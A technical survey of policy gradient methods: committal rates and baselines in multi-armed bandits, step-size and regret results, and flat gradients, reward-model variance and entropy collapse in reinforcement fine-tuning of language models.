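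Under softmax ascent, each pull of the worse arm widens the gap x between the two logits by 1.8ηuₜ, which shrinks as the better arm becomes less likely. Since uₜ is about e^(−x), e^x grows by about 1.8η per pull, and uₜ is about 1/(1.8ηt). The sum of 1/t is infinite, so with probability 1 the learner eventually tries the better arm. The same argument applies after any later run of bad pulls.

This table shows both methods for η = 1 and equal initial logits.

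| Pulls so far, all of the worse arm | Chance of such a run, NPG | Chance of such a run, softmax | Chance that the next pull is the better arm, NPG | Chance that the next pull is the better arm, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 14% | 29% |
| 10 | 39% | 15% | 0.004% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 1.1% | 10⁻³⁹¹ | 0.06% |

With NPG, the learner has a 39% chance of never pulling the better arm. The total failure rate is higher, because a learner can also settle on the worse arm after trying the better one. A step size of 0.1 reduces the 39% chance to about 0.1%, but no positive step size reduces it to zero.

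Softmax ascent avoids this trap, but doing so can take a long time. The chance that it has not yet tried the better arm after t pulls falls in proportion to t^(−1/(1.8η)). At η = 1, this chance is about 0.02% after a million pulls. At η = 10, the exponent is so small that a million times as many pulls only halves the chance.

### The committal rate

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, turn this comparison into a general criterion. They measure how fast the policy would commit to an arm a if the learner pulled it at every step. The committal rate κ(a) is the supremum of the α for which 1 − π(a) shrinks at least as fast as 1/t^α. Sampled softmax ascent has a committal rate of 1 for every arm, and sampled NPG has an infinite rate.

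The sum of 1/t^α is finite exactly when α is above 1. So if any suboptimal arm has a committal rate above 1, the learner has a positive probability of pulling that arm forever. To converge to the best arm with probability 1, the learner must therefore have a rate of at most 1 for every suboptimal arm. This condition isn't sufficient, because an algorithm that never changes its policy has a rate of zero but doesn't converge to the best arm.

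Dividing the gradient by its length also gives geometric convergence for slot machines with exact gradients, and it also has an infinite committal rate with sampled ones. Each pull raises the pulled arm's logit by at least η/√2, whatever its reward. With two arms, the average change in the better arm's logit is

η (π(better) − π(worse)) / √2

The rewards have dropped out of this formula. On average, the update favours whichever arm is already more likely.

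### Speed or certainty

A high committal rate can make a policy settle on a bad arm, but fast convergence to the best arm requires one. If Δ is the difference between the two highest rewards, a policy's expected reward falls short of the optimum by at least Δ(1 − π(best)), so the shortfall can shrink as 1/t^α only if the policy commits to the best arm at least that fast.

An algorithm that can't tell in advance which arm is best will often have the same committal rate for all of them. Mei and colleagues consider algorithms with the same rate for the best arm and at least one other, and assume that pulling the best arm every time makes it at least as likely as any other sequence of pulls would. They show that such an algorithm cannot both converge to the optimal policy with probability 1 and have a positive probability of converging to a deterministic policy faster than 1/t.

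The theorem assumes that each arm always gives the same reward, so the trade-off arises because the policy determines which arms are sampled, not because rewards are noisy. Whether all the conclusions also hold for noisy rewards was left for later work.

One way to manage the trade-off is to run a fast method several times and keep the best result. In the two-arm example with η = 1, an NPG run has a 41% chance of pulling only the better arm from the first step, so at least one of nine independent runs will do this with 99% probability. In general, the number of runs needed for a failure probability of δ grows only as log(1/δ).

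Mei and colleagues suggest that this explains why TRPO and PPO, the NPG-related algorithms that practitioners use, give very different results with different random seeds. This is plausible but incomplete, because the NPG theorem covers an update that divides a raw reward by π(a), whereas TRPO and PPO normally use estimated advantages, which already have a reference value subtracted.

### What a baseline changes

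Such a reference value is called a baseline. With a baseline b, sampled NPG changes the pulled arm's logit by

η (r(a) − b) / π(a)

Subtracting the baseline b lowers every logit by the same extra amount ηb on average, which leaves the policy unchanged, so a baseline has no effect on exact gradients. With samples, it determines whether pulling an arm makes that arm more or less likely.

In the two-arm example, a baseline of 0.95 is ideal because every pull of the better arm raises its logit and every pull of the worse arm lowers its logit. NPG then converges to the better arm quickly and with probability 1. It avoids the trade-off because its committal rate is infinite for the better arm and zero for the worse one. But choosing this baseline requires knowing a number between the two highest rewards. With a baseline above 1, every pull makes the pulled arm less likely, and the policy never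 settles on an arm.

A baseline that is too low causes the opposite problem. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, simulated two arms with rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1, so the learner updates as if the rewards were 2 and 1. They ran NPG 100 times for 200 steps at each of three step sizes. The share of runs that converged to the worse arm rose with the step size, from 5% to 14% to 22%.

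Researchers usually add a baseline to reduce the variance of the gradient estimate. Chung and colleagues separated this effect from committal behaviour in an experiment with three arms, with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The initial policy chose the worst arm about 87% of the time and the best arm less than 1%. They computed the baseline that minimises the variance, then added or subtracted ½, which increases the variance by the same amount in either direction.

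With the lower baseline, the policy quickly became deterministic, and some of the 15 runs ended on the second-best arm, as did some runs with the minimum-variance baseline. All 15 runs with the higher baseline reached the best arm. Chung and colleagues prove that the minimum-variance baseline can fail on these three arms, while another baseline with a larger variance succeeds with probability 1, so variance alone cannot explain a baseline's effect.

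A more practical baseline is the policy's mean reward, V. In the earlier example, three arms give rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy chooses them with probabilities 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01. Without a baseline, pulling the second arm raises its logit by 0.92η. With V = 0.893 as the baseline, the increase is only 0.007η. As the policy concentrates on an arm, V approaches that arm's reward, so each further pull of it changes its logit less.

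*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that this lowers NPG's committal rate from infinity to at most 1. NPG then converges to the best arm with probability 1, and its expected error is of order 1/t. The variance of its updates is still unbounded, because an update for a rare arm contains the factor 1/π(a).

The proof assumes the learner knows V exactly. For noisy rewards, the step size also depends on the true mean reward of the pulled arm, so the theorem explains why the baseline works but doesn't give a usable algorithm.

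Convergence can also be very slow. In a simulation with 20 arms, the best arm had a mean reward of 0.97 and the second-best 0.95, with noise of about ±3 on the best arm's reward. The policy initially chose the second-best arm 88% of the time. It kept choosing mostly that arm for about 8 million steps before moving to the best one.

### Softmax ascent with any constant step size

Sampled softmax ascent, also called the stochastic gradient bandit algorithm, keeps exploring even without a baseline. The infinite sum shows that the algorithm never settles into pulling a single arm forever, but it doesn't show that the algorithm converges to the best arm.

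Mei and colleagues gave an early convergence proof in 2021, but it uses a step size proportional to the length of the exact gradient, which the learner doesn't know. The proof also assumes that the average of the sampled runs follows the exact-gradient path, which is not true in general because the gradient is a nonlinear function of the logits.

*Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) proves global convergence for a small constant step size. The step size doesn't have to shrink because the noise in the updates vanishes as the policy becomes deterministic. However, the proof requires a tiny step size, at most Δ²/(40K^(3/2)) for K arms with rewards between −1 and 1.

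*Small steps no more* (2025) removes this limit. If no two arms have the same mean reward, sampled softmax ascent converges to the best arm with probability 1 for any constant step size. Rewards may be noisy but must be bounded. The proof uses the fact that the learner pulls an arm infinitely often exactly when that arm's probabilities over all steps have an infinite sum.

The first part of the proof shows that the learner pulls at least two arms infinitely often. If it pulled only arm i infinitely often, the other arms' probabilities would have finite sums over time, so their logits would change by only a finite amount. Arm i's logit changes in proportion to 1 − π(i), which would also have a finite sum, so that logit would stay bounded too. But with bounded logits, every arm's probability stays above some positive number, so the learner would pull every arm infinitely often, which is a contradiction.

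Now suppose the learner pulled the best arm only finitely often. Among the arms it pulls infinitely often, let j be the worst. The policy's mean reward eventually exceeds r(j), so j's logit drifts downwards and stays bounded above. The best arm's logit stays bounded below because the learner pulls that arm only finitely often. The ratio of j's probability to the best arm's is therefore bounded. This contradicts the fact that j's probabilities have an infinite sum over time while the best arm's have a finite one. Repeating a similar argument for one arm after another shows that the probability of every suboptimal arm tends to zero.

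The paper tests this on four arms with mean rewards of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4. For these arms, the earlier theorem permits step sizes up to about 0.00007. The table shows the results of ten runs of a million steps at each of four much larger step sizes.

| Step size | Runs still far from optimal after a million steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 10 |
| 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 | 1 of 10 |
| 1,000 | 3 of 10 |

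Among the runs that succeeded, those with larger steps ended closer to the optimum. The paper leaves open why large steps also cause longer plateaus. A possible reason, suggested by the two-arm calculation, is that a larger η makes the better arm less likely to be chosen after each streak of bad pulls, so the learner takes longer to try it again.

### The cost of waiting

This wait increases regret, the total reward that a learner loses compared with always pulling the best arm. Good bandit algorithms have regret that grows only as the logarithm of the number of pulls n. In the two-arm example with η = 1, the expected number of the first n pulls that come before the learner first tries the better arm grows as n^0.44, and is about 550 for a million pulls. The regret therefore grows faster than a logarithm, even though convergence is certain.

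Logarithmic regret thus requires smaller steps. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Baudry and colleagues that a step size above the gap between the two best arms can lead to more than logarithmic regret. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026) gives an upper bound for K arms. If η is at most of order Δ²/(Δ_max log n), where Δ_max is the largest gap between the best arm and any other, the regret is of order

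K log K · log n / η

At the largest permitted step size, this grows as log² n. The paper calls the restriction on η "disappointing", but a lower bound in the continuous-time analysis suggests that the square of Δ is unavoidable. *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026), which also works in continuous time, proves convergence with probability 1 for every constant step size, but proves logarithmic regret only for step sizes up to order 1/K.

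### Problems with many states

The failures carry over to problems with many states, because a slot-machine problem is an MDP with one state. The positive results are harder to extend. *Small steps no more* states that its analysis does not immediately apply to general MDPs. Its proof relies on a fixed ranking of the arms, which a general MDP does not have.

*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* does extend its result for NPG. With a start distribution that covers every state, NPG with the baseline V(s) converges to the optimal policy with probability 1, and its expected error is of order 1/t. The learner must know the exact Q and V of its current policy, so only the choice of states and actions is random. The constant in the bound again depends on the lowest probability the policy gives an optimal action during the run, which can be extremely small.

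Natural actor-critic methods replace the exact values with estimates from a second model, the critic. They can then update with an estimated value for every action, instead of dividing one sampled reward by the probability of the action taken. *Policy Mirror Descent with Temporal Difference Learning* (2025) reports that an earlier tabular method of this kind comes within ε of the optimum with about 1/ε³ samples, up to logarithmic factors.

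### How many samples a general policy class needs

For a general smooth policy class, the standard guarantee concerns only stationary points. Suppose the value is β-smooth and the gradient estimate has variance σ². A small step of size η then raises the value on average by at least

η‖∇V‖²/2 − βη²σ²/2

The second term comes from noise. The step size must be of order ε² for the method to keep making progress until the gradient has length ε. Each step then gains about ε⁴, and since the total gain is bounded, the method needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples. *Momentum-Based Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) traces this rate for plain policy gradient to general results on stochastic gradient descent. The paper's own method reuses earlier gradient estimates to reduce the order to 1/ε³, but it still guarantees only a small gradient.

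Reaching the optimum requires a further assumption. Weak gradient domination states that there are constants χ and ψ such that for every parameter vector θ

V* − V(θ) ≤ χ‖∇V(θ)‖ + ψ

The constant ψ allows for a policy class with limited expressive power. If ψ is zero, a policy that falls short of the optimum by g has a gradient of length at least g/χ. With a step size of order g², each step gains about g⁴, so halving the shortfall takes about 1/g³ steps. As with projected ascent, the last halving takes most of the steps, so reducing the shortfall to ε takes on the order of 1/ε³ steps in total. If ψ is positive, the method comes within about ψ + ε of the optimum. *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (2024) analyses sampled gradient methods in general under this assumption.

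*Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient is Nearly Minimax-Optimal* (2026) proves that, under weak gradient domination and standard regularity conditions, policy optimisation needs at least on the order of 1/ε² samples to reach accuracy ε in the worst case. Methods that use earlier samples to reduce the noise in new gradient estimates can nearly match this bound. They need about a hundred times as many samples for ten times the accuracy, while plain policy gradient needs a thousand times as many.

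The assumption itself is demanding. *Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods* (2023) gives a version of the inequality that amounts to

V* − V(θ) ≤ (M/m)‖∇V(θ)‖ + √ε_bias/(1 − γ)

where M bounds the length of ∇log π, m is a lower bound on the eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix, and ε_bias measures how badly the policy's gradients represent its advantages. For two arms with a single logit, the Fisher matrix is the number p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the better arm. It tends to zero as the policy becomes deterministic, so no positive m works for every policy. A Gaussian policy with a fixed spread can satisfy the condition because it never becomes deterministic. For softmax policies, the condition excludes the near-deterministic policies where sampled NPG gets trapped and softmax ascent slows down.

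## Fine-tuning language models with rewards: flat gradients in a very large softmax policy

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, a neural network computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The model is therefore a softmax policy whose state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far and whose action is the next token. The transition appends that token to the state. After pretraining the model on large amounts of text, developers often fine-tune it with a policy gradient method such as PPO. The reward usually arrives once, when the response is complete. It comes either from a second model trained to predict human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether the final answer to a maths problem is correct.

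### What carries over from the theory

The derivative of the expected reward with respect to a token's logit is again the probability of reaching the state, times π(a|s), times the advantage. Suppose a correct solution requires the right token at 20 points, and the model picks it with probability ½ each time. The model then succeeds with probability 2⁻²⁰, or about 10⁻⁶, and the derivative for the right token is about 5 × 10⁻⁷ at each point. As in the long corridor, the derivative is small at early points because the choice there hardly changes the chance of success, and at late points because the model rarely reaches them.

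A single choice that the model gets right one time in a million gives about the same success probability. In that case, the gradient is small because π(a|s) itself is small, as on the softmax plateau with three slot machines.

Training always starts from a prompt, so it reaches a half-finished solution only if the current model writes it. The distribution mismatch coefficient is infinite because the start distribution gives half-finished solutions zero probability. If the prompt already contained the first half of the solution, 10 choices would remain and the success probability would rise to about 0.1%.

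The convergence theorems for softmax ascent do not apply to language models, because they assume a tabular policy. In a language model, all states share the network's parameters, so a change that improves responses to one prompt can improve or worsen responses to others. The gradients are also estimated from a few sampled responses per prompt. The natural policy gradient is impractical at this scale, because it requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column for every parameter.

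### Reward spread limits the gradient

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove a bound that holds for any network with a softmax output. For rewards between −1 and 1, the gradient of the expected reward V(x) for a prompt x satisfies

‖∇V(x)‖ ≤ 6Lγ · STD^(2/3)

Here L is the length of the response, and STD is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's responses to x. The factor γ is the largest norm of the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the parameters, so it measures how strongly the parameters can affect the logits.

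The proof separates responses whose reward is within c of the average from all others. If every response had the same reward, the gradient would be zero, because shifting probability between responses would change nothing. Responses within c of the average therefore contribute at most 2Lγc to the gradient. By Chebyshev's inequality, the others have total probability at most STD²/c², so they contribute at most 4Lγ · STD²/c². Setting c = STD^(2/3) gives the bound.

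The reward spread is small under a near-deterministic policy, but also under a policy that divides its probability among thousands of responses that all fail. Razin and colleagues consider the second case more relevant because language models are rarely near-deterministic over whole responses before fine-tuning.

If the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the probability of a pass is p, the reward's standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is about 10⁻³ for p = 10⁻⁶. This reward also allows a more direct bound on the gradient. Only correct responses contribute to the gradient, each by at most 2Lγ times its probability, so the gradient's length is at most 2Lγp.

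| Success probability | Standard deviation | General bound, divided by Lγ | Direct bound, divided by Lγ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.8 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.02 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.000002 |

The general bound is thus very loose for rare successes, and the true gradient is much flatter than it suggests.

Estimating the gradient from samples makes the problem worse. GRPO, a widely used variant of PPO, samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If all responses in the group fail, the prompt contributes no gradient. *Knapsack RL* (2025) calculates that a prompt with a 1% success rate needs 229 responses for a 90% chance of a non-zero gradient. At a success rate of 10⁻⁶, the same formula gives 2.3 million. Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the update when a success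 occurs, but with groups of eight it multiplies the average update by only about 2.6.

### Experiments with exact and sampled gradients

Razin and colleagues tested this on GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using PPO on the small models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three of the datasets had many prompts with low rewards and almost no reward spread. On one of these, NarrativeQA, the correlation between a prompt's initial reward spread and the change in its mean reward was 0.48 under PPO and 0.05 under supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce given answers.

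These results could also reflect poor sampling. Razin and colleagues therefore built classification tasks with so few possible outputs that they could compute exact gradients. They pretrained networks on images or sentence pairs with several labels per example, then rewarded a single label. For some examples, the rewarded label was not one of the pretraining labels, so almost every likely output had the same low reward. Policy gradient failed to learn these examples in a reasonable time, while supervised training learned them quickly. The flat gradient was enough to stall learning without sampling noise.

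The difference arises because supervised training follows the gradient of log π instead of π. If each response had its own logit, the derivative with respect to the correct response's logit would be 1 − p under supervised training and p(1 − p) under policy gradient, where p is that response's probability. For linear models with orthonormal inputs and equally likely wrong labels, Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to classify an example correctly grows at least as fast as 1/STD² under policy gradient and at most as fast as log(1/STD) under supervised training. With a standard deviation of 10⁻³, 1/STD² is a million and log(1/STD) is about 7.

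A short supervised phase before PPO was also the only remedy that worked on NarrativeQA. For each of the other remedies, the table shows the one of three settings that gave the highest training reward.

| Training on NarrativeQA | Training reward | Test reward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with default settings | 0.101 | 0.116 |
| PPO with a higher learning rate | 0.053 | 0.048 |
| PPO with a higher softmax temperature | 0.077 | 0.118 |
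| PPO with an entropy bonus | 0.080 | 0.113 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then PPO | 0.537 | 0.544 |

Using only 1% of the labelled examples and 40% of the usual supervised steps still gave 96% of the final reward achieved with the full supervised phase. Supervised examples also teach the task directly, so larger gradients aren't necessarily why the final reward was higher. But PPO also increased the reward roughly 5 to 18 times as much after the supervised phase as without it, as we would expect if small gradients had been the obstacle.

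### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

When a learned model supplies the reward, its designers can influence the spread of the rewards. They usually judge the model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs it ranks correctly. A model that scores every good response 0.501 and every bad one 0.500 ranks them perfectly but produces almost no gradient.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that as the average reward variance shrinks, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. The proof shows that higher derivatives vanish along with the gradient, so the gradient cannot suddenly grow. The theorem covers general language models but assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps. For tabular policies, the paper also proves that training with a perfectly accurate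 reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with an almost completely inaccurate one, and that which reward model works better can depend on the initial policy.

In their main experiment, they fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, on prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. They used a strong existing reward model as the true reward, in place of human preferences. They trained five reward models to imitate it and built a sixth that ranked every pair correctly but compressed the differences in reward.

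| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the model's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, highest variance | 0.630 | 66% |
| Learned, lowest variance | 0.314 | 59% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True ranking, compressed differences | 0.111 | 100% |

Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on the less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, a learned reward even worked better than the true reward. The increase in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy. These correlations come from a handful of reward functions, one of them designed to be accurate but flat, so they don't mean that accuracy is harmful. With longer training, inaccurate reward models made the true reward level off sooner and sometimes fall.

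Scaling up all rewards by a constant increases their variance, but it also amplifies the sampling noise. In preliminary experiments by Razin and colleagues, this scaling didn't change the results.

### Entropy collapse

Training can make a model near-deterministic early on, even if its responses are varied at the start. *DAPO* (2025) reports that under plain PPO and GRPO, entropy fell quickly and the responses to some prompts became nearly identical. Researchers call this entropy collapse.

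For a tabular softmax policy, a small change in the logits changes the entropy by approximately

−Cov(log π(a), change in the logit of a)

where the covariance is over actions drawn from the policy. Raising the logits of tokens that are already likely therefore lowers entropy, and raising those of rare tokens increases it. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, measured this covariance during training and found it mostly positive. This is plausible, because a pretrained model's likely tokens are often good ones, and sampling rarely finds the good tokens that are unlikely.

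Shen (2025) proves in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* that, for tabular softmax policies, the gradient's norm is at most twice the policy's entropy. The gradient therefore shrinks toward zero as the entropy does, but it can also be small when the policy still produces varied responses, if all of them fail.

How much entropy a model needs is less clear. Cui and colleagues related performance R to entropy H by fitting the formula R = −a·e^H + b to training runs without entropy control. The formula caps performance at b − a, its value at zero entropy. But Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, used an adaptive bonus to keep the entropy of a 7-billion-parameter maths model near its initial level. The model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 maths competition kept rising and exceeded that of the run without the bonus. Across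 benchmarks, the correlation between entropy and average accuracy ranged from −0.89 to +0.63. The formula therefore describes a common pattern in uncontrolled runs rather than a limit on what training can achieve.

### Keeping the policy varied

One cause of collapse is clipping, the limit that PPO and GRPO place on changes in a token's probability, usually about 20% per batch. A token with probability 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1. *DAPO* raises the upper limit but leaves the lower one unchanged. When Jin and colleagues raised the upper limit from 20% to 28%, entropy no longer collapsed and even increased. They also found that collapse was worse with less diverse training data and with more updates per batch. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) points out that changing the clipping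 limit cannot help if training makes only one update per batch, since clipping does not affect the first update.

Cui and colleagues instead restrict the updates of the tokens that contribute most to the covariance. verl's *Recipe* (2025), which summarises their results, reports that a KL penalty on these tokens raised the average score on seven maths benchmarks from 38.6 to 40.6 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8 to 52.2 for a 32-billion-parameter model. With the higher clipping limit, the larger model averaged 47.2.

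The evidence on a plain entropy bonus is mixed. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found that a larger bonus prevented collapse and improved test results, but Shen found little benefit. Shen attributes this to the bonus pulling the policy towards the uniform distribution over a huge vocabulary in which almost every token is wrong. In an artificial problem with 100,000 actions, the bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal but not when fewer than five were. Shen therefore computes the entropy only over tokens that already have high probability under the model, which performed better than the plain bonus. This can keep the policy from abandoning plausible alternatives, but it doesn't help with a correct token outside that set.

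### Does training find solutions the model almost never produced?

If the gradient is proportional to the success probability, training should mainly improve performance on problems that the model already solves sometimes. Yue, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Fine-tuned models did better at k = 1, but the base models they were trained from overtook them at large k on every benchmark. On one maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128.

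More recent results are consistent with this. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), the base model, given 64 attempts per problem, solved all 29 problems that training had fixed. It succeeded on 23.5% of single attempts, so the gradient on these problems was far from flat. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts and its fine-tuned version solved 19, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

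Pass@k also counts correct answers reached through faulty reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts only attempts whose reasoning is also correct, and finds that training helps at every k. But lucky guesses may not explain the whole pattern. Yue and colleagues read the base model's successful attempts at 25 hard school-maths problems and found at least one valid solution for 24.

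The clearest evidence on the other side comes from a controlled experiment in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), which pretrained a small model to simplify strings of symbols one rule at a time. The harder problems needed more steps than the length limit allowed, so the model had to combine several rules into one step. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After training with a pass-or-fail reward, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. A 4-billion-parameter language model also learned to simplify logic circuits in ways that it had rarely produced in 1,024 attempts.

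This doesn't contradict the flat-gradient results, because 60% of the training problems in the symbol task were easy enough to solve within the limit. Those problems supplied a gradient, and since all problems share the same parameters, what the model learned from the easy ones carried over to the hard ones. A tabular policy could not transfer learning this way.

In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) isolated this effect on a graph-search task that the base model never solved. Denser rewards, diversity incentives and better credit assignment all failed, but adding easier examples worked without any change to the algorithm. Partial credit can also supply the first gradient. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model was first rewarded for the share of software tests its programs passed. After the reward was changed to pass-or-fail, the model's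 success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose to nearly 100%.

Other methods change how much each prompt counts. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) drops prompts on which the model always succeeds or always fails, which saves computation but excludes the hardest ones. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives hard prompts more weight, and the model keeps producing at least one correct response on more of them than it does with GRPO. A prompt with no correct responses still contributes no gradient.

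None of these experiments can show that a solution was absent from the base model, since softmax gives every response a positive probability. If the model's chance of success is 10⁻⁶ per attempt, 1,024 attempts will include a success only about 0.1% of the time.

### What the pretrained model has to supply

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure the quality of the starting point by a coverage coefficient, the largest ratio of a response's probability under the optimal policy to its probability under the pretrained model. The optimal policy here maximizes the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the pretrained model, a common penalty in fine-tuning.

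For softmax policies with linear features, they prove that any algorithm that accesses the model by sampling from it needs, in the worst case, a number of samples of at least the order of

min(coverage coefficient, e^(R/β))

where R is the largest possible reward. Exploration can greatly reduce the number of responses that need a reward, but it cannot remove this computational cost.

The penalty matters a lot when successes are rare. With a pass-or-fail reward, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of success by e^(1/β). If the initial success rate is 10⁻⁶, the optimal policy for β = 0.1 succeeds only 2.2% of the time. For β = 0.05, it succeeds 99.8% of the time, but the coverage coefficient is about a million.

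Foster and colleagues show that, under stronger assumptions about the features, exploring token by token can replace coverage of whole responses with coverage of single tokens. In the example with 20 even choices, a policy that always succeeds has a coverage coefficient of about a million for whole responses, but only 2 for each token.
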